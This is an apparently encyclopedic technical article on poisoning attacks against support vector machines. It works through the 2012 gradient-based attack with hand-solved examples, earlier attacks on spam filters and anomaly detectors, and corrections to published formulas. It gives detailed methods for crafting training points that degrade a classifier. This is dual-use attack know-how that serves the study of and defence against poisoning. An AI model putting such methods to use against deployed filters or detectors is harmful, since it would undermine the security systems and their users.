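# Poisoning attacks on support vector machines

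## Support vector machines and the poisoning problem

A support vector machine (SVM) is a method for learning, from labelled examples, a rule that sorts new inputs into two classes. Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published the form now in common use in 1995, and security engineers later adopted it widely for spam filtering, malware detection and network intrusion detection. A poisoning attack on an SVM adds or alters training examples so that the trained model performs worse in a way the attacker wants. Such attacks are possible because SVM training cannot distinguish legitimate examples from planted ones. They are worth studying closely because the mathematics of the SVM is explicit enough to show which examples change the rule, and by how much.

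### Learning a rule from examples

A binary classifier is a function that takes a description of an object and returns one of two labels, written +1 and −1. The description is a list of numbers called features. A spam filter may count how often each word occurs in a message, and a classifier for handwritten digits may take the brightness of each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image. The training set is a collection of n descriptions with their labels, (x_1, y_1) to (x_n, y_n). Training means choosing, from some family of functions, one that fits these examples well. But the user cares about performance on other examples. The test error is the share of examples held back from training that the classifier labels wrongly.

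A good fit to the training set implies a low test error only if the training and test examples come from the same source. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) call this the stationarity assumption in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, and note that attackers of a security system have good reason to violate it. For example, if a company retrains its spam filter each week on incoming mail, spammers write some of the training examples.

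### The soft-margin SVM

In its simplest form, an SVM computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and returns its sign. w is a list of weights, one per feature, w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature, and b is a constant offset. The inputs with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more. Many boundaries may separate the same two groups of examples, and training picks the one with the widest empty strip, or margin, around it. The edges of the margin lie where f(x) = 1 and f(x) = −1. They are 2/‖w‖ apart, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so a wider margin means a shorter w.

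Real data seldom leave such a strip empty. The soft-margin SVM therefore lets examples trespass at a price, the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y f(x))

A positive example with a score of 2.5 costs nothing. One with a score of 0.3 is on the correct side but inside the strip, and costs 0.7. At a score of −1 the cost is 2, and it keeps growing in proportion as the example goes deeper into the wrong side. Training solves what textbooks call the primal problem:

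minimise over w and b: ½‖w‖² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i))

The first term is a penalty on w that favours a wide margin, and the second is the sum of the margin violations. The user chooses the constant C, which sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A large C makes the boundary fit individual examples more closely, and as C goes to infinity the result is the hard-margin SVM, which allows no violations. A small C keeps w short and allows more violations. C appears often in work on poisoning because it gives a violation the same weight whether the example is poisoned or legitimate. The problem is also convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. This helps the user, but it equally helps an attacker, since anyone who has the training data and C can reproduce the trained model.

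### Which training points matter

The same problem has a second form, the dual, with one variable per training point in place of one per feature:

minimise over α: ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j (x_i·x_j) − Σ_i α_i

subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C for every i, and Σ_i α_i y_i = 0

Solving it yields w = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i, a weighted sum of training points in which the dual variable α_i measures how strongly point i shapes w. The last constraint requires the total weight on positive examples to equal the total weight on negative ones, so if a planted point receives weight, the weights of other points must change to compensate.

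The quantity g_i = y_i f(x_i) − 1 measures how far point i lies beyond the edge of the margin for its class. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at the optimum and nowhere else, relate g_i to α_i and thereby divide the training set into three groups. Cauwenberghs and Poggio, in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, used this partition to update a trained SVM one example at a time. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, then used it in the attack that founded the subject.

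| Set | Dual variable | Position of the point |
|---|---|---|
| R, reserve points | α_i = 0 | g_i > 0: correct side, outside the strip |
| S, margin support vectors | 0 < α_i < C | g_i = 0: exactly on the edge of the strip |
| E, error support vectors | α_i = C | g_i < 0: inside the strip or on the wrong side |

The name of the set E is slightly misleading, because a point inside the strip but on the correct side of the decision boundary belongs to E even though it is classified correctly.

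Deleting a reserve point leaves every score unchanged, because its term in the sum for w was zero. The remaining points still satisfy the KKT conditions, which hold only at an optimum, so the old solution also solves the smaller problem. Cauwenberghs and Poggio's routine for leaving out one point at a time therefore stops when it meets a reserve point, since there is nothing to undo. Similarly, a new point that the current SVM already places outside the strip, on the side its label calls for, enters with α = 0 and doesn't change the solution. An attacker therefore gains nothing by adding examples that the model already classifies correctly and with confidence.

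An error support vector has α_i = C, the largest weight any point can have, so it contributes C y_i x_i to w. Moving the point deeper into the wrong side does not raise this weight, but the contribution still grows with the length of x_i. The cap on α alone therefore does not stop a distant point from having a large effect on w.

Four points on a line are enough to show all this. Suppose the positive examples are at x = 1 and x = 3, the negative ones are at −1 and −3, and C = 1. Training gives w = 1 and b = 0, so the boundary is at zero. The points at 1 and −1 are margin support vectors with α = 0.5 each, and the two outer points are reserve points. An attacker then adds a point at x = 2 with the label −1. (With the label +1, it would have been a reserve point and changed nothing.) The new optimum is w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which moves the boundary to x = 1. The attack point and the original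 point at 1 are now both in E with α = 1, and the point at 3 has changed from a reserve point to a margin support vector. A new positive example at 0.8, which the clean model classified correctly, is now classified as negative.

Moving the attack point from 2 to 3 does not change the boundary, because the weights on the clean points at −1 and 3 rise from 0.375 to 0.625 and fully offset the move. When the attack point is at x = 5, those weights have reached the cap and cannot rise further. The optimum is then w = 0 with f(x) = −1 everywhere, so the classifier labels every input negative. One attack point among four clean ones is a poison fraction ε of 1/4, far more than an attacker could usually achieve. But the response is similarly uneven with more training data, because points still pass from one set to another as the attack point moves.

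### Kernels

The dual problem uses the inputs only through dot products x_i·x_j. A kernel is a function K(x, z) that acts as a dot product in some transformed space, and putting it in place of the ordinary dot product gives the general decision function

f(x) = Σ_i α_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b

A flat boundary in the transformed space can be a curve in the original one, and training never has to compute the transformation itself. The sets S, E and R keep their definitions. Two kernels serve as running cases in the poisoning literature. The linear kernel K(x, z) = x·z gives back the straight boundary. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and fades towards zero with distance, faster for larger γ. An RBF score is thus a sum of bumps, upward around positive support vectors and downward around negative ones. (The 2012 paper writes γ/2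 where the 2014 chapter writes γ, so the same stated value means a wider bump in 2012.)

The effect of a single planted point depends on the kernel. Under the linear kernel, the point's own term in the score, α_c y_c (x_c·x), grows without limit as the attacker moves x_c outward. Under the RBF kernel, that term never exceeds C and is negligible far from x_c, so any other damage must come from the changes the point causes in the weights of the other training points.

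Kernels also make poisoning harder. The attacker has to submit a point in the input space, such as an email, file or image, but a very harmful point in the transformed space may not correspond to any input. According to Biggio and colleagues, earlier attacks on non-linear methods could specify their malicious points only in the transformed space, so they didn't give the attacker an actual input to submit.

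### The attacker

Work on poisoning usually begins by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) model the contest as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker, who may know the algorithm, then chooses how to corrupt the data. They classify the attacker's goals by the harm caused. Integrity attacks let malicious inputs pass as harmless, availability attacks cause so many errors that the system becomes useless, and privacy attacks extract confidential information. An attack may also be indiscriminate, raising the error over the whole test distribution, targeted at chosen test points, or somewhere in between. Most work on poisoning SVMs concerns indiscriminate availability attacks. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) adds backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants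 a pattern in the training data and later presents it to the deployed model.

An attacker's capability is what they can alter. Someone who writes "che4p" for "cheap" to get past a finished spam filter alters only a test input, whereas poisoning changes the filter itself, which may then misclassify ordinary messages. Poisoning can involve adding points or relabelling them. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe the difference in terms of file permissions. An attacker with "append" access can send new data but cannot edit stored data, which would take "write" access. Appending is often easy. For example, web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks) collect malware samples for training from anyone who supplies them. Relabelling requires influence over the stored data or the labelling process, and such attacks have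 been studied separately since 2011.

The standard poisoning attack on an SVM adds points to the training data. For each point (x_c, y_c), the attacker first fixes the label y_c, then searches for the most harmful x_c, usually within upper and lower limits on each feature. The class with label y_c is called the attacking class, and the other is the attacked class. Control over y_c is a strong assumption. Biggio and colleagues call it an important practical limitation of their 2012 method, since the users of a spam filter, not the spammer, decide which messages count as spam.

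The 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues lists five kinds of knowledge an attacker might have: the training data, how the system turns objects into features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and feedback from the deployed classifier. Their poisoning attacker has the first four and doesn't need the fifth. They acknowledge that few real attackers know this much. One reason to assume it anyway is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Kloft and Laskov apply this principle to learning algorithms. The other reason is that a defender wants to know how bad an attack can get, and a less informed attacker can do no more damage than a fully informed one.

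An attacker without the training data can collect a surrogate dataset, a separate sample from the same source, train a model on it, and prepare the attack against that model. In network intrusion detection, recording passing traffic may be enough. The 2014 chapter gives some evidence of how well surrogates work, but only for attacks that manipulate test inputs. Attackers with 100 surrogate files, labelled by querying the target, evaded SVMs trained on 500 PDF files almost as often as attackers with perfect knowledge. The chapter left the corresponding experiment for poisoning to later work.

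With these assumptions in place the attacker's task takes a definite form. The attacker draws a validation set of m labelled examples, to stand in for the victim's future inputs, and solves

maximise over x_c: Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)), summing over the validation set,

where f is the SVM that results from training on the clean data plus (x_c, y_c)

The attacker maximises the hinge loss instead of the number of errors because an error count changes only in jumps and gives a search no slope to follow. The attacker's problem is bilevel, meaning that it is an optimisation whose constraint is itself an optimisation. The inner problem is convex but the outer one is not, so a search that climbs from a starting point may stop at a local maximum. The 2014 chapter refers to computing the maximum error that poisoning can inflict, but the search yields only the most harmful point it found. Even if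 the attacker knows everything about the system, this result is only a lower bound on the worst case, and finding an upper bound requires other methods.

### Poisoning before 2012

Theorists had considered malicious training data long before anyone attacked an SVM. In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li bounded the error that an adversary can cause by controlling a given fraction of the training set. Kloft and Laskov found such results too remote from the algorithms used in practice. The practical attacks came from computer security. In 2006 James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song attacked Polygraph, a system that learned signatures of malicious network traffic. According to Huang and colleagues, one of the Polygraph attacks added spurious features to malicious samples so that the filter would learn to block harmless traffic with the same features.

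*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known early case, an attack on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of a message's most indicative words. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary vocabulary, which the victim correctly labels as spam, so the ordinary words get high spam scores. When the attacker added 101 such messages, each containing the 90,000 most common words from a collection of Usenet postings, to 10,000 clean ones (ε of about 0.01), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attack added, because at 2% of the messages, the attack messages held about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset.

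In a targeted version of the attack, the attacker guessed some of the words in a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, and sent 300 messages containing those words to a victim with 5,000 stored messages. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the target emails.

The same paper tested a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, which trains small filters with and without each incoming message and discards the message if it does too much harm. On 50 validation messages, every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate emails recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A simple threshold therefore caught all the dictionary messages with no false alarms. The defence failed against the targeted attack, which affects an email that has not yet arrived, so the damage may not show up in the validation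 messages.

Anomaly detectors were the other early targets. These systems learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm at anything too different. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) attacked a detector that summarises a backbone network's traffic by its four main directions of variation, found by principal component analysis (PCA). Traffic that those directions explain badly sets off the alarm. An attacker planning to flood one route adds irregular junk traffic to it during the week before. The variance on that route goes up, the learned directions tilt towards it, and the later flood looks normal. On data from the Abilene network, a 10% increase in traffic on the affected links raised the share of missed attacks from 4% to 24%. A slower variant increased the junk by 5% a week and reached a 50% chance of evasion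 in three weeks. A follow-up paper, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), compared three poisoning schemes and proposed a defence. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) later reported that a detector with a more robust substitute for PCA withstood the poisoning.

Kloft and Laskov took the theory furthest, for a simpler detector. It stores the mean of past data, the centroid, and flags any input further than a radius r from it. An attacker who wants a distant malicious input to pass must drag the centroid towards it, using only points that the detector accepts. The best such point lies on the line from the centroid towards the malicious input, at distance r from the centroid. If the detector averages over all past data, starting from n points, then i attack points move the centroid by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so the number of attack points needed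 grows exponentially with the distance. If it keeps a fixed window of n points and removes the current average as each new point arrives, the shift is i/n radii, and the number needed grows only linearly. With n = 1,000, a shift of five radii takes more than 147,000 attack points in the first case and 5,000 in the second. They also proved that an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of the traffic can never push the expected shift beyond ν/(1 − ν) radii, provided the detector goes on accepting all honest traffic. For ν = 5% that is about a twentieth of a radius, however long the attack lasts. This is an early example of a certificate, a proved bound on what any attack within stated limits can do.

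In each of these systems, the attacker can largely predict how a planted example will affect the model. Adding a word to a SpamBayes attack never alters another word's score, so the best attack message contains every word. Junk traffic raises the variance along its route, and a new point shifts a mean by a known amount. The effect on an SVM is harder to predict because the victim solves the optimisation afresh after each addition, and a new point may have no effect or may change the weights of many others. With a non-linear kernel, the attacker also cannot directly choose where a point lies in the space where the boundary is flat. Earlier work on updating SVMs made the problem tractable. Cauwenberghs and Poggio had shown how to follow the optimal solution exactly as a new point gains weight. While every training point stays in its set (S, E or R), the weights of the margin support vectors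 change in fixed proportion to the new point's weight. When a point moves to another set, their algorithm updates the sets, recalculates the proportions and continues.

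## The 2012 attack: predicting how the SVM moves when one training point moves

An attacker can compute the validation loss for any position of the attack point x_c, but must retrain the SVM each time. For a 784-pixel image, testing a small change to every pixel would take 784 retrainings just to choose the first step. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues found a way to calculate the best direction from a single trained SVM. Their attack trains the SVM with x_c included, calculates how the validation loss would change if x_c moved slightly, moves x_c in the direction of steepest increase, and repeats. The calculation adapts the incremental method of Cauwenberghs and Poggio.

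### An example in two dimensions

Each step of the derivation can be shown on a problem small enough to solve by hand, with a linear kernel, C = 1 and three clean training points: A = (1, 0) labeled +1, B = (−1, 0) labeled −1, and O = (0, 0) labeled +1. Training gives w = (1, 0), with weights α of 0 for A and 1 for B and O.

Every offset b from 0 to 1 gives the same objective value, because a larger b reduces O's loss by as much as it increases B's. Burges and Crisp, in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution*, proved that b can vary like this only when every support vector has the largest weight allowed. If C is the same for all points, the two classes must also have equally many support vectors. Both conditions hold here, with one support vector in each class. All the solutions share the same w, and the example takes b = 0.

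The attacker's validation set is a single point, V = (0.5, 1), with the label +1. Its score is 0.5, so the clean SVM classifies it correctly with a hinge loss of 0.5. (With b above 0.5 the loss would be zero, so this starting value depends on the choice of b. The later values do not, because the poisoned solutions below all have a unique b.)

Now the attacker adds x_c = (0.5, 0.5) with the label −1. Retraining gives A and B weights of 0.75, and O and x_c weights of 1. The weighted sum of the points is w = (1, −0.5), and b stays at 0. A and B lie on the edges of the margin, while O and x_c violate it, so S = {A, B} and E = {O, x_c}. The score of V falls to 0, which puts V on the decision boundary, and its loss doubles to 1.

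### Why the loss has more than one peak

It helps to write out where x_c enters the objective. With Q_ij = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j), a kernel value with the two labels attached, the margin quantity of validation point k is

g_k = Σ_{j≠c} Q_kj α_j(x_c) + Q_kc(x_c) α_c(x_c) + y_k b(x_c) − 1

and the attacker maximises

L(x_c) = Σ_k max(0, −g_k)

Moving x_c changes its own term in the score directly, through Q_kc, and also changes the weights and the offset when the SVM is retrained. The resulting L is not concave, as the example shows. In the table, x_c moves along a vertical line, with b = 0 throughout.

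| Position of x_c | Weight α_c | w | Loss on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −4) | 0.09 | (1, 0.375) | 0.125 |
| (0.5, −2) | 0.375 | (1, 0.75) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1, −0.5) | 1 |
| (0.5, 1.2) | 1 | (1, −1.2) | 1.7 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.67 | (1, −1) | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 3) | 0.17 | (1, −0.5) | 1 |

When the attack point x_c is at a height t between 0.5 and √1.5 (about 1.22), it violates its margin and keeps the full weight of 1. The loss in this range is 0.5 + t, so raising the point does more damage. Above 1.22, the SVM can tilt its boundary far enough to put x_c exactly on the edge of the margin for its label. The point's weight then falls as 1.5/t², faster than its distance grows, and the loss declines as 0.5 + 1.5/t.

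Below the axis, the loss is zero from t = −0.5 down to t = −3, then rises again towards 0.5 as x_c moves farther away. An uphill search along this line finds the peak of 1.72 if it starts at t = 0.5. A search that starts at t = −2 has no slope to follow, and one that starts at t = −4 keeps moving x_c down forever without the loss reaching 0.5.

### How incremental training follows the solution

When Cauwenberghs and Poggio add a point to a trained SVM, they raise its weight α_c gradually from 0 and keep the KKT conditions satisfied for all the old points. While no point changes set, only b and the weights in S can respond. They have to keep every margin support vector at g = 0, and they have to keep the positive and negative weights in balance. For an increase Δα_c, this means

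Σ_{j∈S} y_j Δα_j = −y_c Δα_c

y_i Δb + Σ_{j∈S} Q_ij Δα_j = −Q_ic Δα_c, for each i in S

These are linear equations, with one more unknown than there are points in S. Solving them gives the rates at which b and each weight change per unit of α_c. These rates hold until the new point reaches the edge of the margin, its weight α_c reaches the cap C, a margin support vector's weight reaches 0 or C, or a point in E or R reaches g = 0. The method divides each remaining distance by its rate to find which event comes first, advances α_c to that event, and recalculates the rates.

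In *Incremental Support Vector Learning*, Laskov, Gehl and colleagues (2006) showed that the computation needed for one such advance grows with the square of the number of examples learned so far, and that a better layout of the data in memory made training 5 to 20 times faster. They also covered the case where S is empty, so there is no margin support vector to absorb the change. Any point with g = 0 can then move into S, and if there is none, the method shifts b until one appears. Pavel Laskov later co-wrote the poisoning attack.

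The example starts in this situation, since the clean weights are 0, 1 and 1. A and B both have g = 0, so they move into S. Solving the equations for x_c = (0.5, 0.5) gives Δα_A = 0.75, Δα_B = −0.25 and Δb = 0 per unit of α_c. The attack point's g_c starts at −1.5 and rises by 0.25 per unit, so α_c would have to reach 6 to bring the point to the edge of the margin. α_c reaches the cap of 1 first, and the point joins E. This completes the retraining in a single advance, with A's weight up from 0 to 0.75 and B's down from 1 to 0.75, which is the solution given above.

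### From the KKT conditions to a gradient

The attack uses the same balance of weights for a different change. The point x_c is already in the training set, and now its position moves while the SVM remains optimal. Suppose first that x_c is an error support vector, so its weight stays at C. Let ∂ in front of a quantity stand for its rate of change as one chosen coordinate of x_c increases. A small move changes the kernel values between x_c and the margin support vectors, and b and the weights in S must compensate. Differentiating the conditions g_i = 0 for i in S, and the condition Σ_j y_j α_j = 0, gives

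Σ_{j∈S} y_j ∂α_j = 0

y_i ∂b + Σ_{j∈S} Q_ij ∂α_j + α_c ∂Q_ic = 0, for each i in S

In matrix form, with s standing for all the points in S, this is

```
[ 0     y_sᵀ ] [ ∂b   ]           [ 0     ]
[ y_s   Q_ss ] [ ∂α_s ]  =  −α_c  [ ∂Q_sc ]
```

The matrix on the left is the kernel matrix of the margin support vectors, bordered by their labels. Cauwenberghs and Poggio use the same matrix, and only the right-hand side differs. Biggio and colleagues call this an adiabatic update, a term from physics for a change slow enough that the system stays in equilibrium.

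The solution of the system says how the SVM responds, and the product rule turns that into the response of each validation point:

∂g_k = y_k ∂b + Σ_{j∈S} Q_kj ∂α_j + α_c ∂Q_kc

Since the loss of point k is −g_k when it is positive, the gradient is

∂L = −Σ_k ∂g_k, summing only over validation points with a positive loss

Leaving out the other validation points avoids the undefined slope at the corner of the hinge loss. Points well outside the strip contribute nothing, even after a small move of x_c.

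In the formula for ∂g_k, the last term is the direct effect of x_c on the validation point. The first two terms describe how the offset and the margin support vectors compensate when the SVM is retrained. An attacker who used only the last term would overlook this compensation, which may cancel much of the direct effect. The position of x_c enters the derivatives only through kernel values, so the same derivation works for any differentiable kernel.

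For the example, S = {A, B} and α_c = 1. When x_c moves to the right, the system is

```
[  0   1  −1 ] [ ∂b   ]     [ 0 ]
[  1   1   1 ] [ ∂α_A ]  =  [ 1 ]
[ −1   1   1 ] [ ∂α_B ]     [ 1 ]
```

and its solution is ∂b = 0, ∂α_A = ∂α_B = 0.5. The direct effect on V is −0.5, and the growth in the weights of A and B contributes +0.5. The two cancel, so a horizontal move achieves nothing. When x_c moves upwards, the right-hand side is zero, because A and B lie on the horizontal axis and their kernel values with x_c don't change. The weights stay where they are and only the direct effect remains, with ∂g_V = −1. The gradient of the loss is therefore (0, 1).

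A step of 0.1 in that direction takes x_c to (0.5, 0.6). Retraining gives w = (1, −0.6). The score of V becomes −0.1, so the SVM now misclassifies it, and its loss becomes 1.1, exactly the value predicted from the gradient.

### Solving the system in practice

Biggio and colleagues solve the system with a formula that first inverts Q_ss, the unbordered kernel matrix. In the example, every entry of this matrix is 1, so it is not invertible, although the bordered 3-by-3 matrix is. The problem is fairly general with a linear kernel, because the rank of Q_ss cannot exceed the number of features d, but an SVM in d dimensions can easily have d + 1 margin support vectors, since it has d + 1 parameters to fix. Solving the bordered system directly avoids the need to invert Q_ss. The conference proceedings also misprint the formula, omitting a factor ζ = y_sᵀ Q_ss⁻¹ y_s in front of the inverse of Q_ss.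 The version that Biggio and colleagues posted online restores it.

In *CAttackPoisoningSVM*, a module of the Python library SecML, Biggio and Demontis use the bordered matrix. They add 10⁻⁹ to its diagonal before inverting it, to guard against the remaining cases where no inverse exists. If S is empty, their code returns only the direct term.

The system appears to need solving once for every coordinate of x_c, but a rearrangement reduces this to a single solve. Keerthi, Sindhwani and Chapelle, in *An Efficient Method for Gradient-Based Adaptation of Hyperparameters in SVM Models*, had a friendlier purpose, to choose settings such as C and the kernel width by following the gradient of a validation measure. Their approach carries over to the attack if the coordinates of x_c take the place of the settings. Writing M for the bordered matrix, the attacker solves

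M v = Σ_k (y_k, Q_sk), summing over validation points with a positive loss

once for v. Each component of the gradient is then α_c (v_s · ∂Q_sc − Σ_k ∂Q_kc), where v_s is v without its first entry. In the example, v = (0, 0.75, −0.25), and the two components come out as 0 and 1, as before. The poisoning attack is thus close to model tuning run in reverse, with one training example as the setting and a higher validation loss as the aim.

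### The sign in the published formula

Biggio and colleagues give the gradient in their equation (10) as the sum of the ∂g_k. The loss is the sum of the −g_k, so this expression has the wrong sign and points in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Their 2014 chapter repeats it unchanged. In the example, it gives (0, −1), and a step of 0.1 in that direction moves x_c to (0.5, 0.4) and lowers the loss on V from 1 to 0.9. A program that followed the printed formula would stop after one step, because the algorithm ends when the loss no longer increases. In the published experiments, the error rises over hundreds of iterations, so the original code presumably had the right sign.

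*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives a later formula that has the correct signs and contains the bordered matrix directly. It uses plain kernel values instead of labelled ones, so its α_c has to be the signed weight y_c α_c. Using the ordinary non-negative dual variable would give the wrong direction for every attack point labelled −1.

### When the attack point lies on the margin

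So far x_c has been an error support vector. Its margin quantity g_c was negative and free to change, so the system needed no equation for it. If x_c is instead a margin support vector, α_c becomes an unknown and g_c must stay at 0 as x_c moves. This adds a row for x_c to the system, but the published version of that row is incomplete.

This is because x_c appears twice in the condition g_c = y_c f(x_c) − 1 = 0, as one of the training points that determine f and as the input at which f is evaluated. The published right-hand side, with the derivative that Biggio and colleagues list for the linear kernel, accounts only for the first. The missing term is y_c ∂f(x_c), where ∂f(x_c) is the slope of the decision function at x_c with the trained model held fixed. This term involves every support vector, including those in E. The rows for the other margin support vectors need no correction because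 those points do not move.

The omission can change the outcome. For example, at x_c = (0.5, 1.5) the SVM has w = (1, −1), b = 0 and α_c = 2/3, and the loss on V is 1.5. A, B and x_c all lie on the edges of the margin, and in two dimensions these three conditions determine both components of w and the offset b. The published system treats the conditions as fixed, which implies that moving x_c has no effect on the classifier and gives a gradient of (0, 0). But when x_c moves, its condition changes too. With the missing term included, the gradient is (2/3, −2/3), and a step of 0.1 in that direction raises the loss to about 1.6.

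The method of Keerthi and colleagues would have included this term automatically, because it differentiates every entry of the KKT system that depends on the chosen setting. The SecML code of Biggio and Demontis applies the shorter formula whenever α_c is not zero, although a comment beside the test gives a stricter condition that would rule out any weight below C. An inaccurate direction can waste steps or end the search early, so the reported damage may be less than the attacker could cause. It does not exaggerate the damage, because the attacker retrains at each new position and measures the true loss there.

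### The search

The full attack takes the training data, a validation set, a label y_c and a step size, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy a point from the attacked class, flip its label to y_c, and use it as the first x_c.
3. Retrain with x_c included.
4. Compute the gradient of the validation loss and rescale it to length 1.
5. Move x_c by the step size in that direction. If it leaves the permitted region, project it back onto the boundary.
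6. Repeat from step 3 until the validation loss rises by less than a small threshold.

The starting point matters because the gradient has α_c as a factor. A reserve point has α_c = 0, so its gradient is zero and the search cannot continue. In the example, any attack point labelled −1 and placed to the left of x = −1 is a reserve point, because the clean SVM already confidently classifies inputs there as −1. A copy of a point from the attacked class, with its label flipped, normally starts on the wrong side of the boundary for its new label, so it violates the margin and has α_c > 0. For example, copying O and flipping its label would put x_c at (0, 0) with α_c = 1 and a gradient of (0, 1).

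Biggio and colleagues warn that a start too close to the attacking class may still fail, because x_c can become a reserve point during the search. The search cannot recover from this, but the attacker can restart it from another point, which also helps with the local maxima. In one experiment, they ran the search from five starting points and kept the best result.

The step is small because the gradient is valid only while S, E and R keep their members. In incremental training, the solution changes at a constant rate as α_c grows, so one can calculate exactly how far to go before a point changes set. Moving x_c also changes the kernel values, so the weights generally don't change at a constant rate, and the next change of set is harder to locate. Biggio and colleagues therefore use a small constant step. They rejected a line search, which tries several step lengths along the same direction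 and picks the best, because updating the solution after a long step could take too much computation. After each step they compute the new solution from the clean one by incremental training. They add that an attacker with enough computing power can train a full SVM each time instead.

Starting from (0.5, 0.5) with a step of 0.1, the search in the example goes straight up. The loss increases by 0.1 at each of the first seven steps and reaches 1.7 at (0.5, 1.2). The eighth step crosses the height of 1.22, where x_c passes from E into S, and the loss drops to 1.65. The search stops there. The published algorithm returns the last position it visited, so the attacker ends up with (0.5, 1.3), which is slightly worse than (0.5, 1.2). An attack point at (0.9, 1.37) would have produced a loss of 1.87, but the search never moved sideways because the gradient had no horizontal component at any step.

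Later versions of the attack replaced the constant step. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* describes a line search that reduces the number of gradient calculations by repeatedly halving an interval, with at most 20 trials per direction. The search usually converged after about 100 iterations, and its limit was 1,000. In the example, a line search would have found the peak at 1.22, but it would also have needed a correct gradient there to go further.

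Because each feature has its own limits, the permitted region is a box. Projecting a point onto the box replaces any coordinate beyond a limit with that limit. If both features in the example had to lie between −1 and 1, x_c would stop at (0.5, 1), with a loss of 1.5. Some limits follow from the type of data. For example, a pixel cannot be darker than black.

Strictly speaking, a soft-margin SVM with a fixed C has a bounded validation loss under the linear kernel, although Biggio and colleagues say the loss is unbounded and give this as a further reason for bounding x_c. Setting w = 0 and b to the label of the larger class gives a training objective of 2C for each point in the smaller class. The minimum can't exceed that total, so ‖w‖² is at most 4C times the size of the smaller class, wherever the attacker puts x_c. The same argument limits b if the clean data contain both classes. With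 w and b limited, so is the loss on any fixed validation set. The loss stays bounded because α_c falls once x_c is far enough away, as the table above shows. But the loss can peak well outside the range of real data, and then the box determines where the search ends.

### Adding several points

An attacker can usually add more than one point, and Biggio and colleagues extend the attack to this case by repeating it. They optimise one attack point, add it to the training data permanently, and then search for the next point against the poisoned SVM. Each round solves the same problem, so the derivation needs no change.

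This procedure is greedy because it doesn't revisit earlier points after adding later ones, even though attack points affect one another. In the example, the two positive points can have a total weight of at most 2. The weights of the two classes must balance, so the negative points, clean and planted, are also limited to a total of 2. After the first attack, B has a weight of 0.75 and x_c has a weight of 1, which leaves only 0.25. A second attack point labelled −1 could have a weight above 0.25 only if B or the first attack point lost weight. The best position for the first attack point alone may therefore be a poor one once a second is added.

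Moving all the points at once would account for these effects, but the search would cover every coordinate of every attack point. The number of possible starting sets would also grow quickly, because the attacker would have to choose which group of training points to copy. Biggio and colleagues left both problems open. A greedy attack gives a lower bound on the damage that a given number of points can do, and the bound may become looser as the number grows.

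## Non-linear kernels and the first experiments, 2012 to 2014

The attack point x_c enters the gradient only through kernel values, so attacking an SVM with a curved boundary requires only one new formula, for how K(x_i, x_c) changes as x_c moves. Biggio and colleagues give this formula for three common kernels in their 2014 chapter.

| Kernel | K(x_i, x_c) | Derivative with respect to x_c |
|---|---|---|
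| Linear | x_i·x_c | x_i |
| Polynomial of degree p | (x_i·x_c + R)^p | p (x_i·x_c + R)^(p−1) x_i |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖x_i − x_c‖²) | 2γ K(x_i, x_c) (x_i − x_c) |

R is a constant that the user chooses. Each derivative is a list with one number per input feature, for example one per pixel. Multiplying it by the labels y_i y_c gives the ∂Q_ic of the previous section, and the rest of the calculation goes through unchanged. The result is a direction in which to change the pixels themselves, even when the SVM draws its flat boundary in a transformed space that the attacker never computes. (The 2012 versions of these formulas carry an extra factor, the step size t. It makes no difference, because the search rescales the gradient to length 1.)

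### Why the attacker needs an input

A kernel implicitly maps each input x to a vector φ(x) in a transformed space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. An attacker could try to find the most harmful vector in that space, where the geometry is simple, and then look for an input that φ maps to it. This search is called the pre-image problem. Kwok and Tsang (2004), in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, point out that an exact solution typically does not exist. According to *Preimage problem in kernel-based machine learning*, only a few vectors in the transformed space have a valid pre-image.

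With the RBF kernel, for example, K(x, x) = 1 for every x, so every input maps to a vector of length 1. The midpoint between the vectors of two different inputs is shorter. With γ = 0.5 and inputs a distance of 2 apart, its length is about 0.75, so no input corresponds to it. One can look for the input whose vector comes closest, but Kwok and Tsang note that the usual iterative method for the RBF kernel is numerically unstable and sensitive to the initial guess. They replaced it with a direct calculation from the distances to nearby training examples, which avoids both problems but still gives only an approximate answer. They used it mainly to remove noise from images, where an approximate answer is good enough. An attacker needs a more accurate one, since a small displacement can turn a harmful point into a reserve point.

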